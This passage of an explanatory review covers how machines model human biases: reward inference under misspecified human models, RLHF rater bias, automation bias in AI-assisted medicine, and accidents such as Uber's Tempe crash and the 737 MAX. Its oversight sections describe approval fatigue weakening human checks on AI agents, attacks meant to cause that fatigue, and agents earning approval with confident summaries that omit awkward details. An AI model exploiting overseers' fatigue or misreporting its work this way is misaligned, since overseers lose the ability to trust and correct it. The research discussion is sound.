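The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. Nothing constrained the planner to behave sensibly, so the network learned explanations that fitted the data but were useless for inferring what people wanted.

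Learning the planner helped on average, but the network planned imprecisely. When the simulated person was optimal, an exact planner recovered goals worth 98.1% of the possible reward, while the learned planners recovered goals worth about 87%. The exact planner also scored over 97% with the overconfident and underconfident people, even though it assumed they were optimal. Both still headed for the best square, and the machine only needed to identify that square. When the overconfident person also chose noisily, the score fell to 9%. A bias ruins reward inference only when it changes the part of the behaviour that reveals the goal, as it does when the driver stops to avoid a ticket.

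Shah and colleagues call their first assumption strong because people may have different biases in different tasks, as the gambling studies suggest. The biases a machine learned from the driver's bets might not apply to the driver's choices at a yellow light.

### When a wrong model is worse than none

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much using the wrong model of human behavior worsens a machine's inferences about people's goals. They used simulated people because a real person's true reward function is unknown, so they couldn't have checked the machine's answer against it. They created each bias by changing one part of the Bellman equation, which reinforcement learning uses to calculate the value of a situation. They scored the machine by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the true reward, so a lower score is better.

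Watching the cautious driver can leave the machine with a worse estimate than it started with. Its log loss was 0.69 at even odds, but if the ticket is really only as bad as losing $500, its log loss after ten stops is about 5.0. Chan and colleagues found the same thing in small, randomly generated decision problems, where treating a systematically biased person as noisily rational could leave the machine worse off than keeping its starting guess.

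In many cases, a machine that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed people were noisily rational. When the simulated person was short-sighted, even the wrong formula for short-sightedness helped.

They also found that biased people can reveal more about their goals than rational ones, provided the machine has the right model of the bias. In one simulation, a driver merged into traffic and the machine had to work out which of four rewards the driver had, which takes two bits of information. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the reward, so the machine learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead revealed one of the two bits, because the short-sighted drivers who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake, while the others merged.

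The bias that Chan and colleagues call "Prospect" was the only type with no setting at which people's behaviour was more informative than rational behaviour. It replaces a gain of r with log(1 + r), and treats losses the same way but multiplies them by a loss-aversion factor. The logarithm brings rewards closer together, so that 1 and 4 become 0.69 and 1.61, which may be why people with different goals acted too much alike.

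This version of prospect theory doesn't change probabilities, so it isn't the bias that made the driver stop. The nearest match in the study is the illusion of control, which raises each probability to a power and rescales the results to add up to one. With a power of 0.69, it would turn a 5% chance into about 12%, close to the weight in the ticket example. This bias with a power of 0.1, which turns 5% into 43%, was one of the most informative settings in the study. The exception may therefore apply to how prospect theory values gains and losses, and not to how it weights probabilities.

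Tian and colleagues included probability weighting in their model of two people leaving a room, then used the model to infer each person's rewards from their paths. From 100 pairs of simulated paths, their algorithm inferred rewards that had an average correlation of 0.88 with the true ones, compared with 0.54 for a standard method that ignored risk attitudes. It also identified how far ahead each person reasoned about the other in 86% of cases for one person and 92% for the other. However, the same model had generated the paths, so the algorithm already assumed the right type of bias. The standard method also ignored how people reason about each other, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from prospect theory.

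A machine can also be wrong about which options a person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper one. A robot that thinks the shopper compared the two will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. A model of risk attitudes would not prevent this error, because the shopper's choice did not involve a gamble. In simulations, such errors usually did not change the robot's plans enough to matter, and the median loss was zero for every type of error tested. In the worst cases, though, the robot inferred the opposite of the true reward.

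### Do small errors in the model stay small?

No model of human behaviour will be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct one leads a machine to infer nearly correct goals. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one. Let g* be the list of numbers that describes a person's true reward, and ĝ the list the machine infers. Let P be the person's actual behaviour, and Q the behaviour the machine's model predicts for the same reward. KL(P‖Q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between P and Q, the same measure of error that Kwon and colleagues used.

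The discouraging theorem applies when actions can vary continuously, like a car's speed. Take any model, any set of observations and any positive number ε, however small. There is a possible person for whom KL(P‖Q) is below ε in every situation, and yet

‖ĝ − g*‖² > ½ × max ‖g − g′‖²

The right-hand side is half the largest squared distance between any two rewards the machine considers possible, so the error can exceed 70% of the full range.

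To prove this, Hong and colleagues gave an imaginary person a bias that affected exactly the actions the machine happened to observe. Suppose people choose a number between 0 and 1, and someone who wants low numbers also overvalues a tiny region next to 1. The bias hardly changes the person's overall behaviour, but if the machine's only observation is a 1, it will infer that the person wants high numbers. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that real biases are unlikely to coincide so exactly with the actions a machine observes.

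For the encouraging theorem, both P and Q must be strongly log-concave. This means that as the reward numbers change, the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards by at least some amount c, which is greater than zero. Roughly, once an increase in some reward has made an action less attractive, a further increase can't make it attractive again. Then

E‖ĝ − g*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(P‖Q)]

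The average on the left is over the sets of observations the machine might see, and the average on the right is over the situations the person gets into. The squared error is at most a linear function of the model's error, as measured by the divergence, so a better model reduces this upper bound. But halving the divergence reduces the bound on the unsquared error by only about 29%.

The bound is also weak when c is small, as it is for people who choose very noisily. Suppose a ticket is as bad as losing $600 for some driver. A 5% chance of a ticket is then as bad as the $30 fee, so the noisily rational model predicts that the driver will stop half the time. Suppose the driver actually stops 57% of the time, a divergence of only about 0.01. The machine then infers that the ticket is as bad as losing $656 if θ is 0.1, but $1,164 if θ is 0.01.

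Log-concavity can fail in simple cases. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move when a certain reward is low or high, but not when it is in between. They also tested their conclusion on data from ten people who played Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash early. The goal the machine had to infer was a single number, the position of the landing pad. As the researchers moved the machine's model of the players from near-optimal play towards the way they actually played, the machine's error about the goal shrank, with no sudden failures.

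*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies when the noisily rational model can safely be wrong. If a person might take any action but is always most likely to take the best one, a machine using this model will infer a reward function with the right best actions, whatever the pattern of mistakes. A model that assumes perfect choices is not robust to any misspecification. The noisily rational model loses its guarantee when a bias makes a worse action the most likely one. Examples are the cautious driver at the light and the people in the cup-stacking experiment, who mostly built the stable tower.

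Even this guarantee holds only in the environment where the machine watched the person. Skalse and Abate show that if the effects of actions or the discount rate change, none of the standard models of human choice can guarantee that the inferred reward will identify the best actions, even if the model describes the person exactly. This undermines one of the main reasons for inferring rewards, which is to use them in new environments.

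Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures the size of the errors on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all courses of action alike, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. If the machine is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future, the error can reach about 0.5. For example, a reward function might charge a driver $1,000,000 for entering a road and refund $1,010,101 one step later. If the driver discounts each step by 1%, the two amounts cancel out and don't affect behaviour. At a discount of 2% per step, the driver would lose about $10,000 by entering and would avoid the road. A machine that has the discount rate slightly wrong can therefore mistake one reward function for a very different one. The same holds if the machine is slightly wrong about the probabilities the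 person acts on, which is likely when people treat a 5% chance as 11%.

The two sets of results seem to conflict largely because one set covers goals that nobody has, like the million-dollar charge. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the data best, and they tested rewards described by one unknown number. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, though they note that ruling some out in advance might avoid their worst cases. They also object that two rewards can rank everything in opposite orders and still be very close by Hong and colleagues' measure of distance. The encouraging theorem is the better guide for a machine that only has to estimate how much a driver minds a ticket. The warnings apply more to a system that has to infer what people value in general from their behaviour, with few assumptions.

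### Giving less weight to suspect choices

Developers also use reward inference to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare answers and developers fit a reward function to the raters' choices. Raters may have false beliefs as well as biases, and *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites earlier methods that try to infer a person's goals and mistaken beliefs together.

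*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies the rationality coefficient with the answer that a rater is judging, so a choice that a bias probably influenced counts as weaker evidence. Some earlier methods used one coefficient for everything. Others lowered it for a whole question, which also discards the judgement of raters who avoided the bias.

A machine could treat the driver's choices the same way. If it lowered θ from 0.1 to 0.01 for choices that involve small chances, ten stops in a row would raise the probability of the $700 hypothesis from 50% to only 62%. The machine would still have good reason to ask the driver before paying a lawyer $550. But it would learn just as slowly from a driver who really minds a ticket as much as losing $700.

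## People's biases in relying on machines

A radiologist who reads a scan alongside an AI system's suggestion has to decide how far to rely on the suggestion. This is different from weighing a risk, as a driver does when considering the odds of a ticket at a yellow light. People make systematic errors in both kinds of decision, and much of the evidence about reliance comes from doctors doing something close to their normal work.

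### Bias and reasonable reliance

Automation bias is following a machine in place of one's own judgement. It is easy to confuse with complacency, a lapse of attention in which a person monitors a machine less than its record and the stakes warrant. A radiologist who only glances at scans that an AI system has marked as clear is complacent, even if the system makes no mistakes that day. A radiologist who notices a shadow but reports the scan as clear because the system did shows automation bias. One who never opens the system's report, even though it would help, shows algorithm aversion.

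Following a machine is not in itself a bias. Suppose a doctor working alone classifies 80% of heart sounds correctly as normal or abnormal, and an AI system gets 96% right. If they make their mistakes independently and disagree about a patient, the probability that the system is right is

(0.96 × 0.20) / (0.96 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.80) = 0.86

so the doctor should usually give way. If the system's accuracy drops to 50%, the same calculation gives 0.20, and a doctor who still gives way will be wrong four times out of five. The doctor behaves identically in both cases. Only someone who knows how often the machine is right can tell whether the behaviour is a bias.

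People also defer to machines for reasons unrelated to judgement. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that researchers found doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who thinks the system is wrong might therefore follow it for protection in court, and a better display would not change that.

It is hard to tell good reliance from bad outside the laboratory. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the tool flagged, but by the second year only 12%. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have started checking less carefully. Patient mortality did not change, which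 suggests there was no serious harm, though mortality is a crude measure of diagnostic mistakes. The number of scans each radiologist read per month also nearly doubled, which is a reason to worry that they paid less attention to each one.

### Why people stop checking

Checking a reliable machine's work feels pointless. If a system makes one mistake in a thousand cases and each check takes two minutes, someone who checks everything spends about 33 hours for every mistake they have a chance to catch. That is too long to spend on catching a misfiled invoice, but it may be worth it for a missed tumour. Either way, the checker does hundreds of checks in a row that find nothing.

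A short run of correct advice may be enough to make people check later advice less carefully. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms rated correctly from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers. The product did not exist, so these figures show how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not how often a working system would mislead them.

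Workload makes checking even harder, because people short of time have to skip something. AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, can produce more than anyone has time to read. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who have to follow an agent's reasoning, plans and output while it is still working. Even experienced software developers take shortcuts, such as assuming code is correct if it passes its tests.

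In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower problem, which Mitchell and colleagues apply to AI agents. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, but the operator must still take over when the machine fails, which is when skill matters most. Lost practice is not a bias, and it can even make deference reasonable. If the doctor's accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, it makes sense to defer to any system that is right more than 60% of the time. The doctor is then right to rely on the machine but can no longer act as a check on it.

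Many agents ask for permission before they do something consequential, such as deleting a file. A person who gets a hundred requests a day will answer about 2,000 in a working month, and will probably be used to saying yes by the time a dangerous one arrives. This leads to approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both call approval fatigue a core weakness of human oversight, and Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to cause it.

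Anthropic's data in the same document suggest that experienced users let agents act without approval more often, but also interrupt them more often. This is evidence that experience doesn't only make people careless. These users may be watching the work itself instead of answering approval requests, which could be a better use of their attention.

User fatigue could also corrupt training data. If a developer counts every approval as a sign of good work, tired users will reward whatever is easiest to approve, such as a confident summary that leaves out awkward details, and the developer will mistake this bias for a preference. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk but do not show it happening in a deployed system.

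### Doctors working with a failing system

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors notice when an AI system stops working. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI recommendation for each. They told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but they had edited the recommendations by hand so that 90% were correct in the first ten cases, 60% in the next ten, 50% in the ten after that and none in the last ten. In the last ten, the picture on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound, as a further clue to the malfunction.

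Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten cases to 58% in the last ten. They must have agreed with the machine in 42% of those last ten cases, since every recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

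Half of the participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, and could then revise it. Mitchell and colleagues, among others, recommend this step to encourage people to think for themselves first. It brought no benefit in this trial. In the last ten cases, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. This is weak evidence that judging first does harm, because the researchers had predicted the opposite and the gap comes from the final stage of a small trial.

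The doctors who judged first gave initial answers that stayed about as accurate throughout, but their confidence in those answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the doctors responded to disagreement by doubting themselves instead of the AI.

Trusting the AI was reasonable at the start, given what the researchers had said about it, but the later evidence against it was strong. A doctor who is right 80% of the time should disagree with a 96% accurate system in about two cases out of ten, and with a system that is always wrong in about eight. The chance of eight or more disagreements in ten cases with a 96% accurate system is less than one in 5,000. Participants who judged first could have detected the problem by counting their disagreements with the AI, even without being told which answers were right.

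The participants had also relied too little on the AI while it was accurate. In the first ten cases, it was right 90% of the time, nine percentage points more often than they were with its help. A doctor can evidently rely too little on a system while it works and too much on it after it breaks.

The trial is a limited guide to what happens in hospitals. Eighteen of the 48 participants were final-year medical students, and everyone went through the four levels of reliability in the same order, so tiredness may have affected the results. Real systems may also fail more gradually, which could make the failure harder to notice, although a doctor in a clinic can examine the patient as well as a recording.

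Language models can make bad advice more persuasive because they give reasons along with the diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025, in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers left one group's recommendations unaltered and inserted errors into three of the six available to the other group. Physicians in the group with faulty advice scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% in the other group. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76% of cases, compared with 91%.

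All of these physicians had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically, so such training does not remove the problem. But the trial had no group without AI, and part of the gap may have come from correct recommendations helping one group. Even doctors who rely on AI the right amount should diagnose better with good advice than with bad advice. The trial therefore can't show how much of the difference was automation bias, or whether the faulty advice was worse than none.

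### Blaming the wrong adviser

A person advised by several machines also has to work out which of them to stop trusting. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this by analysing how 26 people played a naval game. Each player commanded five aircraft. One AI adviser recommended how many should defend the player's carrier, and another how many should attack the enemy's. Each person played six games, making a decision every minute for up to seven minutes and then seeing a final score.

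Neither adviser gave the best advice. The defensive adviser favoured launching several aircraft as soon as the enemy arrived, although players scored higher when they launched late and gradually. The other adviser favoured attacking early, but the timing of attacks affected the score less. Players should therefore have changed how they defended after a bad game, but many kept the same defence and delayed their attacks instead. Players also moved towards more cautious strategies after heavy losses, while milder losses had no reliable effect.

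Parakh and Feigh interpret this as misplaced blame, made worse by scores that arrive only after a whole series of decisions. But their evidence is the players' behavior, and a player might hold aircraft back as a precaution without blaming either adviser. On either reading, a model that predicted only that people trust AI less after a failure would be too crude, because players changed the decisions that mattered less. The experiment also links biases about reliance to attitudes to risk, since a reaction to losses changed whose advice people followed.

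### Whether people and AI do better together

Individual experiments can show that people rely on machines badly, but not how much this reduces performance overall. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23.

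The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone. When the AI outperformed people, adding a person produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
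| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

One analysis found that in over 95% of the human-AI systems it covered, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. It suggests that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong places. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

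These averages cover very different experiments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the review found no overall effect when it counted only studies from 2022 and 2023. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) object in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that most of the experiments gave people no chance to find out when the AI was right. Only ten of the 74 papers included conditions where participants learned the correct answers. With this feedback, people using AI did slightly better than the better of person and AI alone (0.12), and without it they did slightly worse (−0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI gave explanations, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without.

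This fits the finding that people choose differently when they learn the odds from experience. But no study in the set varied only the feedback, so something else about those experiments may explain the difference. Many hospitals would also struggle to provide quick feedback, since it can take months to find out whether a scan that looked clear really was.

The same shortfall appears with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since built *AutoAnalysis*, which uses AI agents to find studies, read them and extract the results. Its October 2026 run covers 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (−0.35). The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage by hand, and the second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results. Still, the earlier review found the same pattern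 in an almost entirely different set of studies. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that clinicians with a language model did not always outperform the model alone.

The experiments measure average performance on a set task, so a person who lowers it may still be useful in high-stakes work, either to catch a rare disaster or to take responsibility for the decision. But the heart-sound trial gives little reason to assume that such a person makes up for the lower average by catching breakdowns.

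### When doctors give AI too little weight

Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) gave professional radiologists an AI system's predictions as probabilities and found that the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which re-analyses their data, reports that the radiologists showed automation neglect, meaning they gave the AI's evidence less weight than it deserved.

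Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of disease before anyone looks at the scan. After reading it, the radiologist estimates a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI, using independent evidence, estimates 90%, or 9 to 1. Multiplying the odds gives 9 to 4, a 69% chance of disease. But a radiologist who gives the AI's evidence half its proper weight multiplies by the square root of its odds, 3 to 1, and gets 3 to 4, or 43%. If the hospital orders more tests only when the chance is above 50%, this patient will not get them, and the radiologist will have spent time on the AI's prediction without changing the decision.

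If doctors can't weigh an AI's predictions properly, a hospital may do better not to show them the predictions. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these errors, most cases should go either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone. In a hypothetical set of 100 scans, the AI makes high-confidence predictions on 60 and gets 99% of those right, but it gets only 70% of the other 40 right. The radiologist is right 85% of the time on both kinds. Working alone, the AI gets about 87 scans right and the radiologist 85. If the AI handles those 60 and the radiologist reads the other 40 unaided, they get about 93 right, and the radiologist doesn't have to decide how much to trust the AI.

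Few experiments have tested such a division. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review found only three that assigned parts of a task in advance, and the average gain across them was small and could be due to chance. In *AutoAnalysis*, studies that divided the work had better results, but they may have differed in other ways too. Dividing the work also creates a safety risk, because no person sees the scans the AI keeps. If the AI failed as it did in the heart-sound trial, while staying just as confident, nobody could notice unless radiologists also read a random sample of its cases.

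Radiologists gave AI too little weight in this experiment and far too much in the mammography experiment. The mammography readers saw a definite rating from a product that had just been right ten times in a row, whereas Agarwal's radiologists saw a probability. That may explain the difference, but the experiments also differed in other ways. A designer therefore can't assume that a whole profession trusts AI too much or too little.

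### What a model of reliance could add

A model of reliance needs at least two numbers for each person and kind of case: c, the chance that the person accepts correct advice, and w, the chance that the person accepts wrong advice. If the machine is right with probability a and there are only two possible answers, the accuracy of the person and machine together is

a × c + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

A person improves on the machine only if the wrong answers they catch outnumber the correct answers they overrule. If the machine is right 95% of the time, someone who overrules 2% of its correct answers has to catch 38% of its mistakes to break even. The result for fake hotel reviews is what we would see if people overruled a random 9% of the AI's answers.

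The formula also shows how a well-meant warning can reduce accuracy. Suppose a person working with the 95% accurate machine accepts 98% of its correct answers and catches 30% of its mistakes, and is therefore right 94.6% of the time. If a general warning about AI errors makes them more sceptical, so that they catch 60% of the mistakes but accept only 96% of the correct answers, their accuracy falls to 94.2%. The same warning would help if the machine were right less than about 94% of the time, or if missing a mistake were much worse than overruling a correct answer.

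A system that could estimate c and w might decide case by case whether to show its advice, add a warning or hand the case over. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) argues that AI advisers have to be personalised to benefit experts reliably. The radiologists in the lung-clot study differed widely, with some rejecting half of the clots the AI flagged and others accepting nearly all of them. A radiologist also responds to the same system many times a week, so the system gets far more data on that person than a car gets on one oncoming driver.

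A log of responses shows only whether the person agreed, so the designer has to know which advice was right to separate c from w. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them, and watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. They acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and employers could use the data to judge staff.

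In medicine, the study closest to a test of adaptive advice varied its accuracy ratings by case, not by doctor. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The ratings were averages from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who did not.

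This is a useful gain from a simple addition, but the trial favoured any measure that makes people more sceptical, because half of the recommendations contained errors. Even a general warning might have helped. A light that turns red only for doubtful advice should do less damage than a general warning when errors are rare, but the trial did not test that. It combined the light with the benchmark figure, so we can't tell which of them worked. The light would also fail to flag an error that all the models shared.

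Some robots adapt to the individual they work with. A wrong model of trust can do harm, but Chen and colleagues' table-clearing robot raised its team's score by predicting when its partner would step in. That result makes adaptive advice plausible for doctors too, although the robot gets feedback on its predictions within seconds, while a diagnostic system may not receive the true diagnosis for months.

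### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats automation bias as a safety issue. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on the system's output.

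These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

Awareness is a modest requirement, since physicians with 20 hours of training still did worse when given bad advice. Article 14 doesn't set the share of errors an overseer should catch, and its clause on bias covers only over-reliance, not the tendency to ignore good advice. Schlicker and colleagues propose that regulators and hospitals first define successful oversight. It could mean that the person and the AI together outperform the AI alone, or at least do no worse than the person alone. In their trial, participants did worse than the AI while it was working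 well, and worse than unaided judgement once it began to fail.

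## Accidents traced to wrong assumptions about human behaviour

A wrong assumption about people can be part of the human model that a machine uses while it runs, or part of its designers' safety analysis. For example, an autonomous car might predict that an oncoming driver will stop when the driver won't. In the safety analysis, the manufacturer might assume that the person in the driver's seat will take over within two seconds of an alarm. The car doesn't use this second assumption while driving, but engineers may have relied on it when they decided how many sensors the car needed.

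Premise 2 of the argument, that machines mispredict people if they ignore bias, is about the models a machine uses while it operates, but most of the documented accidents involve assumptions made during design. These accidents can show that misjudging people is deadly without showing that a machine should have a model of human bias. An accident supports the whole argument only if the people involved acted in a way that the machine or its designers did not expect, a cognitive bias caused this rather than surprise, poor training or missing information, and an explicit model of that bias could have prevented the harm.

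### Uber's crash in Tempe

The clearest case of a faulty running model is a crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then nearly 110 metres away, travelling at about 43 miles per hour, and hard braking on a dry road would have stopped it in about 30 metres.

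Uber's software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, so it never classified Herzberg as one. Instead, it switched several times between labelling her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each label came with its own expected path, and with each switch the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it had no track showing that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane. When it predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds remained. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres, to stop the car from reacting to false alarms, and this used up most of the remaining time.

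Uber's software misjudged human behaviour because it left out the possibility that people cross away from crosswalks, not because it ignored a cognitive bias. People cross where it is convenient, which is often sensible. Prospect theory describes how a person weighs the available options, so modelling the pedestrian as biased rather than rational would have changed nothing while that option was missing. Counting where people cross roads would have corrected the omission, and so would a rule to slow down for anything moving towards the lane, whatever its label.

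A wrong design assumption contributed to the same crash. Uber could accept the one-second delay because it expected the operator in the driver's seat to brake in an emergency. The operator was looking down at a phone streaming a television show until about a second before the impact. The NTSB gave her inattention as the probable cause, and also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

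This part of the crash fits the argument better, because inattention during long, uneventful drives is systematic and predictable. Suppose the software meets a hazard it can't handle once every 10,000 miles. If the operator looks away 1% of the time, such a hazard will occur with nobody watching once every million miles. If the operator looks away a third of the time, it will happen once every 30,000. Even a rough estimate of inattention would have shown that a single operator was a weak safeguard. But that calculation belonged in the safety analysis, and the car did not have to do it while driving. After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car and began monitoring them in real time.

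### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s. On each flight, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was dangerously high, and new software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. MCAS acted on one sensor at a time and had no model of the pilots.

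Boeing made the wrong assumption in its hazard analysis. According to the magazine Flying, Boeing expected pilots to recognise an MCAS malfunction as runaway trim, a familiar fault in which the tail surface that sets the aircraft's pitch keeps moving by itself. Boeing therefore left MCAS out of pilot training. A US House committee that investigated the crashes reported in 2020 that Boeing had also assumed pilots would respond in four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator in 2012.

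Assumptions about how pilots will respond to a failure determine how reliable the equipment has to be. Under US certification practice, a failure that would destroy an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, while one that only gives the crew some extra work may occur once in 100,000. Boeing put unintended MCAS activation in normal flight in the milder category because it assumed pilots would correct it. If such a failure occurred once in 100,000 flight hours and one crew in ten didn't respond in time, an aircraft would be lost every million hours, a thousand times the limit for catastrophic failures.

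NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined how Boeing had tested its assumption about how pilots would react. Boeing had simulated the nose-down movement without the sensor fault that would cause it. In the real flights, the same fault also set off a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) quotes the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, as saying that "the crews did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed". Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, let manufacturers make such assumptions without clear direction on how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots.

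Boeing and the FAA misjudged the pilots, but it is hard to find a cognitive bias in what the pilots did. The Lion Air crew had never heard of MCAS. The Ethiopian crew had received instructions after the first crash and cut power to the trim motor, but they could not turn the trim wheel by hand at the speed they were flying. Stress may well have narrowed both crews' attention in a predictable way. But the NTSB expressly left analysis of the pilots' actions to the accident investigations in Indonesia and Ethiopia, so its report can't be evidence of any particular bias. A third crew had encountered the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight and landed safely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a set of case studies from Georgetown University, reports the board's finding that pilots responded differently on each of the three flights, and never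 as Boeing had assumed. Boeing's analysis lacked a realistic range of responses, including slow and confused ones.

Boeing's repair made the aircraft depend less on what the pilots do, again without using a model of pilots. Reducing that dependence is safer than trying to predict pilots' actions better. The revised MCAS compares two sensors. The FAA's deputy administrator, Dan Elwell, told Congress that it cannot operate if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more, and can operate only once unless the problem has been completely resolved (air101, 2019).

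The changes to certification come closer to what the argument recommends. The board's seven recommendations to the FAA include having manufacturers account for every alert that a failure can set off, and developing "robust tools and methods" for checking assumptions about pilots. An international panel of regulators, in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), also called for assessing new functions by their effect on the whole aircraft, not piece by piece. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires safety assessments to use realistic pilot response times. These changes give designers and regulators better models of human behaviour, but they don't require the aircraft itself to carry one.

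Boeing's design philosophy gives pilots the final say, while Airbus sets hard limits that pilots cannot override in normal flight. Airbus has still had a similar accident. In June 2009, ice made the speed readings on Air France Flight 447 inconsistent, and the autopilot shut off over the Atlantic. The crew then stalled the aircraft and did not recover, despite repeated stall warnings. Kahn and colleagues attribute this partly to a flurry of alerts that made the situation very hard to understand, and partly to the skill pilots may lose when automation does most of the flying. Neither explanation requires a cognitive bias, since even an experienced crew with plenty of recent manual flying could have struggled with that many alarms.

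### Tesla's driver assistance

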